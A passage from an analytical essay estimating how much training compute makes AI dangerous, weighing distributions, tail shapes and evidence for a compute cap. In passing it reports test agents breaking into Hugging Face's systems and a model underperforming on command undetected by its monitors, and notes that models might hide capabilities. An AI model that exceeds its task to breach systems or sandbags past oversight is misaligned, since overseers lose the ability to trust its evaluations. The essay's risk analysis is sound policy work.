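The thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The dates in the table therefore depend partly on where each company set its thresholds.

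In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This evidence of danger doesn't depend on anyone's threshold. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. If Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest, the agents' models took less compute, so less than about 10^27 FLOP was enough to train models that could breach a real company. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack, so this bound assumes a large amount of inference.

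One successful break-in doesn't show that the agents could have defeated many well-protected targets. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but a compute cap has to work even when developers use no safeguards.

### What a capable model says about the onset

If a model has a dangerous capability, the onset lies at or below its training compute, but we can't tell how far below. A similar model that cannot be made dangerous would show that the onset is above its own compute. Together, the two would confine the onset to an interval, which statisticians call interval censoring. Similarly, if a patient tests negative for an infection and then positive a year later, a doctor knows the infection began between the two tests but not exactly when.

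The illustrative distribution, with its median at 10^29 FLOP, shows the effect. It gives a probability of 15.9% that the onset is at or below 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP turns out to have the capability. Every onset above that level is now impossible, and the remaining 15.9% has to be scaled up to 100%:

P(onset ≤ 10^24, given onset ≤ 10^27) = 0.62% / 15.9% ≈ 3.9%

The probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough has risen from 0.6% to 3.9%, and the median has fallen to 10^26.2 FLOP. If it were also certain that nobody could reach the capability with 10^25 FLOP and the same algorithms, the onset would lie between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with a median of 10^26.3. However, a harmless training run seldom justifies that much certainty about the lower limit.

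Real judgements are less certain than this. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the developer is right about the capability, and that otherwise the original distribution still applies. The probability for 10^24 FLOP is then 0.6 × 3.9% + 0.4 × 0.6%, or about 2.6%.

Secrecy about compute can matter more. If Astra's true figure is between 2.5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the 3.9% could be anything from 2.6% to 6.4%. For Claude Opus 4, if it did have the capability, the range in the table gives anything from 5% to 27%. A government could estimate the onset much better by requiring developers to disclose their models' training compute.

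The bound also falls as algorithms improve. If Opus 4 had the capability in May 2025 and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and algorithms have since become three times as efficient each year, about 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to train a model with the same capability in December 2026. An older and weaker model can therefore give a tighter bound today than Astra does.

### Whether small models give warning

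We learn an upper bound on the compute needed for a dangerous model only after someone has trained one. A cap meant to prevent that depends on warning signs in smaller models, and there may be none if capabilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. GPT-3 family models could do almost no three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their accuracy rose sharply. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Chinchilla did no better than guessing, while Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, did better.

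In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored. A model gets no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so steady improvement in each digit doesn't raise the score much until nearly all the digits are right. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

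Later work supports parts of both views. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, even when the scoring is gradual. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models. This sometimes let them predict an emergent ability from models with a quarter of the compute, a warning of 0.6 OOM. By comparison, the monitored range in MIRI's draft, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, is 2 OOM wide.

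Schaeffer's explanation is less comforting for dangerous capabilities than for school arithmetic, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind for them. An attack with 50 necessary steps fails if one step fails. Suppose a model's chance of error at each step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and that errors are independent:

| Training FLOP | Chance of error per step | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
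|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 10^26 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 10^27 | 4% | 13% |
| 10^28 | 2% | 36% |

A forecaster who measured errors per step would see a regular trend and could predict the rest of the table, while one who only ran the smallest model a hundred times would almost certainly see no success and might conclude that the attack was far out of reach. Measuring errors per step requires knowing what the steps are and having a test for each. Without that, a row of zeros from small models is little evidence about the next tenfold increase, and the forecast should keep a good deal of probability on the onset falling just above the largest model tested. Anthropic lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its own risk assessment.

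### Recent leaps

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up.

Extrapolating a steady trend would not have predicted the rise from 1% to 70.3%, which multiplied the odds of success by more than 230. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as METR's simpler model assumes, it grew about 5.5-fold in those eight months. With that much more compute, even the steepest curve in that model, which describes the automation of AI research, would raise a score of 1% to only about 3%.

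But this jump happened over time, whereas Wei's happened with scale. Between March and November, developers changed their algorithms, training data and software as well as the size of their runs. The set-up alone made a large difference, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when ARC Prize used software adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% for the September model. The jump is therefore better evidence that an onset can fall quickly than that one lies just above today's largest run. The scores also went from almost nothing to almost perfect in months, so few models scored in the range where forecasters can measure a slope.

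OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose from the first High to the first Critical in seven months. Results in biology changed much less. In a test of predicting how well altered viral shells package their contents, OpenAI found a correlation of 0.528 between Astra's predictions and the laboratory results, compared with 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster can't assume that a jump in capability in one field implies a jump in another.

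### Whether the danger has already begun

MIRI's draft cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, and by that standard present models are not dangerous. MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level of capability lies above the best existing models, though it doesn't know how far above. It wrote this before Astra, but the companies' later findings mostly agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is still far from replacing the company's researchers and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model can't replace the rare experts needed for a new biological weapon. Astra also fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level in biology. If superintelligence is the concern, none of these models puts an upper bound on the compute at which AI becomes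 dangerous.

The opposite case is that these models could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Astra has reached the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's policy. If a developer trained an equally capable model and released its parameters, people would have access to those abilities without dependable safeguards. A cap is one of the few rules that could prevent such a release.

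Reassuring test results have also become harder to trust. OpenAI found that Astra could do badly on a test when told to, without its monitors noticing. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's finding about the pace of research does not rule out a large effect, such as the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's later estimate.

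The two sides disagree more about the purpose of a cap than about the models. There is good evidence that an AI able to attack well-defended computer systems can be trained with about 10^27 FLOP and 2026 algorithms, so a cap at the present frontier would be too late to prevent it. Models may well begin to give novices useful help with biological weapons at a lower level of compute, since developers have been unable to rule out such help since May 2025, but direct evidence from laboratories is missing. Governments that want a cap only to prevent superintelligence still have to extrapolate.

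## How much probability belongs at low compute

A cautious cap would be set where the cumulative probability is at most a few per cent, and forecasters have paid the least attention to that part of the distribution. Most of them wanted to predict dates, which depend on the middle. Cotra gives the exact rule for low compute levels in a footnote, and Barnett and Besiroglu put theirs in an appendix. The lower tail can also be lost when someone reuses an estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its training requirement from Cotra's distribution, with a central value of 10^36.5 FLOP and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Yet Cotra puts a quarter of the weight on anchors with medians below 10^33. Omitting the lower tail may do little harm in a model of the economy, but a government that relied on GATE's range would conclude that every cap proposed so far is safe.

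### Learning from runs that did not transform the world

Before any correction, Cotra's lifetime anchor put substantial probability on training runs that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought such a cheap route to transformative AI unlikely, because somebody would already have taken it. AlphaStar had cost about a million dollars to train, and companies would have spent much more if they had expected a large profit. Based on this "efficient markets" argument, she set the probability below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero and left the probability above 10^27 unchanged. Between those values, the correction weakens steadily on the log scale, so half the original probability remains at 10^25. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The correction was also one of her reasons for giving the lifetime anchor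 a weight of only 5%.

Barnett and Besiroglu had the same problem in 2023, when the largest run was about 10^25 FLOP. They considered deleting all the probability below that level. But the density would then jump from zero to a substantial value at 10^25, and most people who had seen 10^25 FLOP fall far short would also doubt that slightly more would be enough. They knew of no principled way to make the correction, so they assumed that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the compute of current runs:

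arrivals per year = (C / C*)^0.3

Epoch AI's model uses a simplified history of training runs, with eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25, none of which produced transformative AI. The chance of that result would be 0.2% if the estimated requirement for transformative AI were 10^23 FLOP, 22% if it were 10^25 and 68% if it were 10^27. Requirements somewhat above the largest run therefore lose probability too. The final distribution gives, for each level of compute, the chance that transformative AI arrives within a year of runs at that level.

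Under this method, the arrival rate only halves with each order of magnitude below the requirement. Even if the requirement were certain to be exactly 10^29 FLOP, a year of runs at 10^24 would have a 3% chance of success. With an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the chance would be 0.1%. Epoch AI fixed the exponent, reasoning that it only determines how smooth the update is. That is reasonable for forecasting dates, but the exponent matters a great deal for a cap at 10^24 FLOP.

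Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) treats each year of research, or each increase in compute, as a trial that could have produced AI able to do virtually any mental work. If the first trial has a 1 in N chance of success, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n) in his preferred version. If each doubling of the largest training run since 10^17 FLOP counts as a trial and N is 100, the roughly 33 failures so far lower the chance for the next doubling only from 1% to 0.75%. Davidson concludes that the failure to build such AI so far is not strong evidence that it is far off. His method is useful for judging the next, larger run, but it can't help with a cap below the frontier because it counts every past run as a definite failure.

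### Danger that nobody has noticed

Nobody could overlook a model that had transformed the economy, but a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for months because it earns its developer nothing and someone has to look for it. OpenAI regards its own test results as a lower bound on what its models can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that fairly simple improvements in the software around existing models will make them significantly more useful. That prediction is about programming, but better software could also bring out a harmful ability that the first tests missed.

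Small models get even less scrutiny. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and says the total number of published models around 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times as high as it projects. Few of their developers have probably run serious tests of whether the models can help with weapons or do autonomous research.

A harmless record should therefore lower the probability of an early onset without removing it. The US Navy reasoned this way in 1968 when it searched for the wreck of the submarine Scorpion. If searchers found nothing in a square of the seabed, that square became less likely to hold the wreck, but they might have missed it. For the onset, let p be the original probability that it lies at or below the largest run, and q the chance that someone would have noticed the danger if it did. If nobody has noticed anything, the probability becomes

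p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The illustrative distribution, with a median of 10^29 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 OOM, gives a 15.9% probability that the onset is at or below 10^27 FLOP. That probability should be lower for a danger that no model has yet shown, such as the full automation of AI research. If runs up to 10^27 FLOP would have had an 80% chance of revealing a danger whose onset was in that range, the probability falls to 0.159 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.159 × 0.8), or about 3.6%. It would be 8.6% with a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and 0.9% with a 95% chance. This calculation does not apply to attacks on well-defended computer systems, where the record is no longer harmless.

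The table applies each treatment to the same illustrative curve.

| Treatment of harmless runs | Probability at or below 10^24 FLOP | At or below 10^25 | At or below 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.6% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| All probability up to 10^27 deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% chance of noticing, up to 10^27 | 0.14% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Cotra's rule | 0.08% | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's random arrivals, with Epoch AI's history | 4.5% | 8.4% | 25% |

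The last row is higher than the first because random arrival spreads each possible compute requirement over many orders of magnitude. Without the history of past runs, the last row's figure for 10^24 FLOP would be 6.8%. A government that accepted a 1% risk would therefore allow runs of 10^24 FLOP under Cotra's rule and forbid them under Barnett and Besiroglu's, even though both methods start from the same beliefs about how much compute is required.

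Assuming a constant 80% chance of noticing the danger is too simple. If the onset were 10^24 FLOP, GPT-6 Astra's run would have used almost a thousand times that much compute, and the danger should have been easier to spot than if the onset were just below 10^27. Raising the chance of noticing to 95% for onsets below 10^25 reduces the probability at 10^24 FLOP to about 0.04%. This is a good reason to worry less about the lower tail, at least for dangers that grow steadily more obvious with scale.

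Adding more harmless runs has less effect than it seems, because developers use similar tests and may share a blind spot. A capable model might hide what it can do, or nobody may have thought of the right attack. If ten developers each had an independent 80% chance of noticing the danger, the chance that all of them missed it would be about one in ten million. But with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot, no number of harmless runs can reduce the probability at 10^24 FLOP below about 0.07%.

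Algorithmic progress also weakens old evidence, because it lowers the onset into a range of compute that people have already tested. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in December 2023, even if it was certainly harmless, rules out only onsets below 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP today. The same progress would lower the two limits in Cotra's rule from 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^20 and 1.4 × 10^24. Her 2020 argument therefore gives almost no reason to doubt that the onset is now at MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24. Cotra expected this, and warned that distributions for later years would put more probability on low compute, possibly below 10^23. Newer runs add evidence, but Astra has been public only since September, so outsiders have had about three months to discover what it can do.

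### The same middle with different tails

An update has to start from some probability curve, and the usual way of drawing one leaves the tail almost entirely to the analyst. An expert typically gives a median and two quartiles, and software finds a curve that passes through them. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, point out that many distributions fit a few such numbers, and that the usual method forces the expert's beliefs into whatever family the analyst picked. Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007), in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, instead treat the expert's curve as unknown. The analyst starts with beliefs about the curve and updates them using the expert's answers, so the result includes uncertainty about the curve's shape.

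Standard software illustrates the ambiguity. According to *Getting Started with SHELF*, a guide to the program that accompanies the SHELF protocol, the program fits both a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution if the user sets no limits on the quantity. The two look similar in the middle, but Student's t has heavier tails, which get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets lower. The program sets this parameter to 3 by default. The user can choose another value, but the program does not estimate it from the expert's answers, according to RDocumentation.

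Suppose an expert puts the median onset at 10^29 FLOP and the quartiles at 10^27.65 and 10^30.35, as in the illustrative distribution. The normal and t curves both match these values exactly. A mixture that puts 90% of its weight on a slightly narrower normal curve and 10% on a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 OOM also matches them exactly.

The skewed curve in the table keeps the median at 10^29 but uses a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude for the lower half, which moves the lower quartile down to 10^27.3.

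| Shape of the distribution | 5% quantile | 1% quantile | Probability at or below 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10^25.7 FLOP | 10^24.3 FLOP | 0.6% |
| Mixture of two normal curves | 10^25.5 FLOP | 10^22.5 FLOP | 1.9% |
| Skewed towards low compute | 10^24.9 FLOP | 10^23.2 FLOP | 2.3% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 10^24.8 FLOP | 10^21.0 FLOP | 3.3% |

Fitting a t distribution instead of a normal to the same three answers from the expert lowers the 1% quantile by a factor of more than 2,000. At 10^27 FLOP, the two curves give probabilities of 15.9% and 17.0%, and no expert could say which is right. Small changes in the answers also matter. The skewed curve's lower quartile is only about a factor of two below the original, which is well within the error of anyone's judgement, but its probability at 10^24 FLOP is almost four times as high.

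Evidence from harmless runs reduces this disagreement. Assuming an 80% chance of noticing danger up to 10^27 FLOP, the 1% quantile rises to 10^25.6 for the normal curve and 10^24.6 for the t. The gap shrinks from 3.3 OOM to 1 because the update removes most of the probability that the two curves placed differently. An analyst with good evidence from harmless runs can therefore worry less about the curve's shape, though a factor of ten is still a large difference for a cap.

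### Evidence for one shape over another

A few factors dominate estimates of the compute requirement, which weakens the usual argument for a normal curve on a log scale. That argument treats the requirement as a product of many independent uncertain factors, whose logarithms add up to a roughly normal distribution. But horizon length alone contributes nine orders of magnitude to Cotra's range. The normal approximation is also least accurate in the tails, which matter most here.

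Statistical theory supports using Student's t distribution when an analyst estimates the spread from a few independent values. The degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of values, so four independent estimates of the onset would give three. Estimates from brains, scaling laws, test results and expert judgement do not meet this condition, because they are not independent and do not all measure the same capability.

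Someone could reasonably skew their distribution towards low compute if they think that an undiscovered training method could be vastly more efficient and that an equally large surprise in the other direction is unlikely. The extrapolation from time horizons was skewed towards high compute, because an error in the slope can raise the estimate by more than it can lower it. Experts can express either skew by giving quartiles at unequal distances from the median, as long as organisers do not smooth out the difference.

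The best argument for a mixture is the possibility, already raised against the tiny time-horizon probability, that the analysis itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula, in which X is a disaster and A means that the argument behind the calculated probability is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The second term matters only when the first is very small. The mixture in the table behaves the same way. Its wide component supplies 83% of the probability at or below 10^24 FLOP, but the mixture's total probability at or below 10^27 is 16.1%, close to the normal curve's 15.9%.

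Flaws are common enough to take seriously. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Software errors can affect the tail in particular. In August 2023 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of its simulations. The bug would have misled anyone reading off a 1% quantile, though someone interested in the median could have ignored it.

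Ord and colleagues note that when a calculated probability is tiny, almost any other value is larger, so a flaw in the argument is more likely to mean that the true probability is higher, although it can also be lower. A second, independent argument helps, because both are less likely to be flawed than one alone. When estimating the onset, this favours combining estimates that do not share inputs over refining a single method.

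The record of past forecasts could help to decide how heavy the tails should be. The rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* imply that Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress over six years was too low by a factor of about 150, or 2.2 OOM. This error in a single input is larger than the standard deviation of the illustrative distribution, and correcting it would lower the estimate of the compute needed. One error does not establish the shape of the distribution, though. Asking an expert a hundred questions about how much compute past models needed for known results would be more informative. If the expert's errors were normally distributed, there would be a 54% chance that no true value fell 5 OOM or more below the expert's median, which is the distance from 10^29 down to 10^24. With the t distribution, that chance would be 3.5%.

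### Whether there is a floor

Student's t also puts its 0.1% quantile at about 10^11 FLOP, which is absurd because a phone can perform that many operations in less than a second. Some minimum must exist, and an analyst could cut the curve off there. A floor at 10^20 FLOP raises the 1% quantile from 10^21.0 to 10^22.5 FLOP and lowers the probability at or below 10^24 FLOP from 3.3% to 2.6%. The tail is still much heavier than the normal curve's.

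Nobody knows the least training compute that could make an AI dangerous. Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation, but not a minimum number of operations for learning to do something. The need for data seems a more promising limit, since a model has to get its knowledge from somewhere. A person would take about 3,000 years to read the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on, so they could read about three billion in 30 years. Training a model with a billion parameters on that much text takes 6 × 10^9 × (3 × 10^9), or about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. This estimate of the minimum is less than 1/50,000 of MIRI's cap. Nobody has shown that so small a model could be dangerous, but the need for data does not rule it out.

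Epoch AI's forecasting model limits how much algorithms can improve, which puts a floor under the compute requirement. Its median estimate is that algorithms could eventually become 5.2 OOM more efficient than they were in 2023, with an 80% interval of about 2 to 12 OOM. If the onset with 2023 algorithms was 10^29 FLOP, it could eventually fall to a median of 10^23.8 FLOP, with an 80% interval of about 10^17 to 10^27. The limit came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, not from physics, and its range is too wide to show whether a cap at 10^24 FLOP would be above or below the floor.

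Governments could gather better evidence by asking several strong teams, under supervision, to get as much of the dangerous ability as they can from 10^23 FLOP with current methods. At MIRI's estimate of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, each full run would cost around $100,000. If the teams had a 90% chance of succeeding when the onset is at or below 10^23 FLOP, their failure would reduce the t distribution's probability at or below 10^24 FLOP from 3.3% to 1.4%. Governments would have to repeat the experiment as algorithms improved.

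## Why the earliest dangerous capability sets the onset

Each probability curve so far has described a single capability, but a government may want a cap to prevent several dangers, each with its own onset. AI might become able to help a novice make a biological weapon at one level of compute, and to break into well-defended computer systems, automate AI research, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control at others. The cap prevents all five dangers only if it is below the smallest of the five onsets, so adding a danger to the list can lower the cap but never raise it.

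### The minimum of several onsets

Let F₁(x) to Fₙ(x) be the probabilities that each of n onsets is at or below x. If the onsets are independent, the probability that at least one of them is at or below x is

P(earliest onset ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − F₁(x)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(x))

The product is the probability that every onset lies above x. At the other extreme, a single unknown quantity might determine all the onsets, so that they are all early or all late. The probability that at least one onset lies at or below x is then the largest of the F values.

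Suppose the onsets of five dangerous capabilities each follow the illustrative distribution, with a median of 10^29 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 OOM. If the onsets are independent, the median for the earliest is about 10^26.7 FLOP. At that compute, each capability has a 12.9% chance of having appeared, so the chance that none has is (1 − 0.129)^5, or about 50%. If the onsets are perfectly correlated, the median stays at 10^29 FLOP. A cap at about 10^24.35 FLOP leaves a 1% risk from each capability, so the overall risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, if the onsets are independent and 1% if they are perfectly correlated.

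Intermediate cases need a numerical calculation. The table assumes that the five onsets are jointly normal in log10 FLOP, with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between onsets | Median of the earliest onset | Overall risk with a cap at 10^24.35 FLOP | Cap for a 1% overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26.7 FLOP | 4.9% | 10^23.2 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 10^27.4 FLOP | 4.0% | 10^23.3 FLOP |
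| 0.8 | 10^28.0 FLOP | 2.8% | 10^23.6 FLOP |
| 1 | 10^29.0 FLOP | 1.0% | 10^24.3 FLOP |

A correlation of 0.5 raises the median noticeably but hardly changes the cautious cap, because jointly normal quantities rarely take extreme values at the same time. Under any form of dependence, the overall risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, which is 5% here. A government that doesn't know the correlation can therefore add the probabilities and get roughly the right answer.

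The shortcut overestimates the risk if very early onsets have a common cause. For instance, a new training method might reduce the compute needed to reach every capability. If such a method accounts for 0.8 percentage points of each capability's 1%, and the remaining 0.2 points come from separate causes, the total is about 1.8%.

### How strongly capabilities move together

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve tests in July 2026, and every pair of tests was positively correlated. More capable models also tend to have more hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.875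 between models' general capability and their knowledge of dangerous biology, and 0.91 between that knowledge and training compute.

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since newer models are better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) removed the effect of model size from an older set of open models, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, as Zhu reports. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 0.43 among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. The first group contained eight models and the second four, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

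The formula needs the correlation between errors in the onset estimates, which is slightly different from what any of these figures measure. Two abilities can be perfectly correlated as compute grows and still become dangerous at 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP. The errors are correlated if an analyst who has overestimated one onset has probably overestimated the others too. Some of the error is common to all the estimates, because nobody knows how much general ability a given amount of compute will produce. The rest is specific to one danger, such as uncertainty about how much help a novice needs to grow a pathogen. If the common and separate errors have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5.

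A biological attack has bottlenecks that a cyberattack lacks. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) divides a biological attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and notes that novices' lack of knowledge and skill has historically protected against misuse. A model that helps only with research leaves them stuck at the later stages. If attackers need AI for all four stages, the danger begins at the largest of the four onsets. If those onsets were independent and each followed the illustrative distribution, the median of the largest would be 10^31 FLOP. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends tests that correspond to the separate steps towards harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a result in which novices with AI help did about four times as well on computer-based tasks, but warns that such results must be interpreted in light of the limits of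 benchmarks. In a cyberattack, by contrast, a model with access to a network and suitable tools can carry out most of the steps itself.

Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that general capability was largely unrelated to how readily models took unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most likely to act unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also very capable, was much less likely to do so.

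It is also unclear why scores on different tests correlate so strongly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Scores would correlate in either world. Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, a developer under a cap could use all its permitted compute on one dangerous ability, so onsets estimated from general-purpose models would be too high.

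Still, Zhu found that a single general score explained 77% of the variation in held-out economic tests, and that using several factors raised this only to 81%. A correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between the onsets of different dangerous capabilities seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it.

If the onsets are positively correlated, evidence of a low onset in one field also makes a low onset in another more likely. If OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra puts the cyber onset at or below 10^27 FLOP, and the correlation between that onset and the onset of automated AI research is 0.5, the illustrative probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough to automate AI research rises from 0.6% to 2.7%. It would stay at 0.6% if the two onsets were independent.

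The onsets are also linked, because automated research could reduce the compute needed to reach the other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if research is automated, all the other threats it lists might develop very quickly.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Leaving a danger off the list amounts to assuming that no amount of compute can produce it. Companies do little to find such omissions. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their commitments to look for new kinds of risk, and none received more than 10%.

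*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats unforeseen dangers as a reason to limit compute. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't cover failures that nobody has imagined, whereas a cap stops a large run regardless of which danger it would have produced. But the cap still has to be low enough, because an unforeseen danger might begin below it.

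An analyst can allow for unlisted dangers by adding hypothetical capabilities to the list. Adding five more independent capabilities with the same illustrative curve raises the overall risk at 10^24.35 FLOP from 4.9% to 9.6%. To bring the risk down to 1%, the cap would have to be 10^22.8 FLOP instead of 10^23.2, a reduction of less than a factor of three. The reduction is this small because the lower tail of a normal curve thins out quickly, and a heavier tail would require a larger one.

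No one knows whether unlisted dangers resemble the listed ones. People may have listed the dangers that need the least compute first, in which case the others need more. They may also have overlooked dangers that need little compute but an unusual combination of skills.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a method that needs no list of dangers. Regulators would give models a broad set of capability tests and lower the compute threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. They would also keep a substantial safety margin, because such tests are imprecise. This would work well if most dangerous capabilities increase with general ability, but it could miss a model that is mediocre at everything except the dangerous task.

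### Fixing the severity first

A critic could object that using the minimum lets the mildest capability on the list set the cap. If the list included writing convincing scam emails, which existing models can do easily, the earliest onset would be far below the frontier, and the cap would have to forbid much harmless training.

The list therefore needs a minimum severity before anyone estimates an onset. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risks in its policy as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which is a considerably higher threshold.

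Dangers above the bar can still differ enormously in severity, and a government might accept different probabilities for them. Suppose it accepts a 5% probability for a danger that could kill thousands of people and 0.1% for one that could kill everyone. If the smaller danger follows the illustrative distribution, the cap for it can be as high as 10^25.7 FLOP. If the greater danger has a median a hundred times higher, at 10^31 FLOP, the cap for it can be no higher than 10^24.8 FLOP. The greater danger therefore determines the overall cap, even though it will probably appear later.

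Governments can also deal with some dangers by other means. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off its main list partly because building one requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which governments can guard directly. It removed persuasion because it thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Against cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes giving defenders advanced AI so they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends several layers of protection against biological misuse, including pre-release tests that cover fine-tuning by attackers.

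Where such measures work, they remove a danger from the list or let a government accept a higher chance of it. OpenAI has an interest in preferring them to a cap, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The measures help least with automated research and loss of control, because outsiders have no defense against these comparable to patching software or locking up uranium.

### How the companies' lists differ

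Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, and that most don't explain what they leave out. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation.

| Company list | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research | Persuasion | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Under study |
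| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and new weapons | No threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, according to Stelling and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of which list of dangerous capabilities to use can completely change the estimated onset. If a government decides that help with known weapons is not severe enough to count, the capabilities remaining at OpenAI's Critical level are new weapons, cyberattacks and fully automated AI research. Those remaining on Anthropic's list are new weapons, automated research and sabotage by misaligned AI.

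If OpenAI's judgement of Astra is right, the earliest onset on the first list is at or below about 10^27 FLOP, and the probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough is 5.1%. On the second list, the probability is 40% for 10^27 FLOP and 1.9% for 10^24 FLOP. Both calculations assume that onsets are independent and follow the illustrative curve, and neither corrects for harmless runs. The two companies agree about most of the dangers, so nearly all of the difference comes from whether cyberattacks count.

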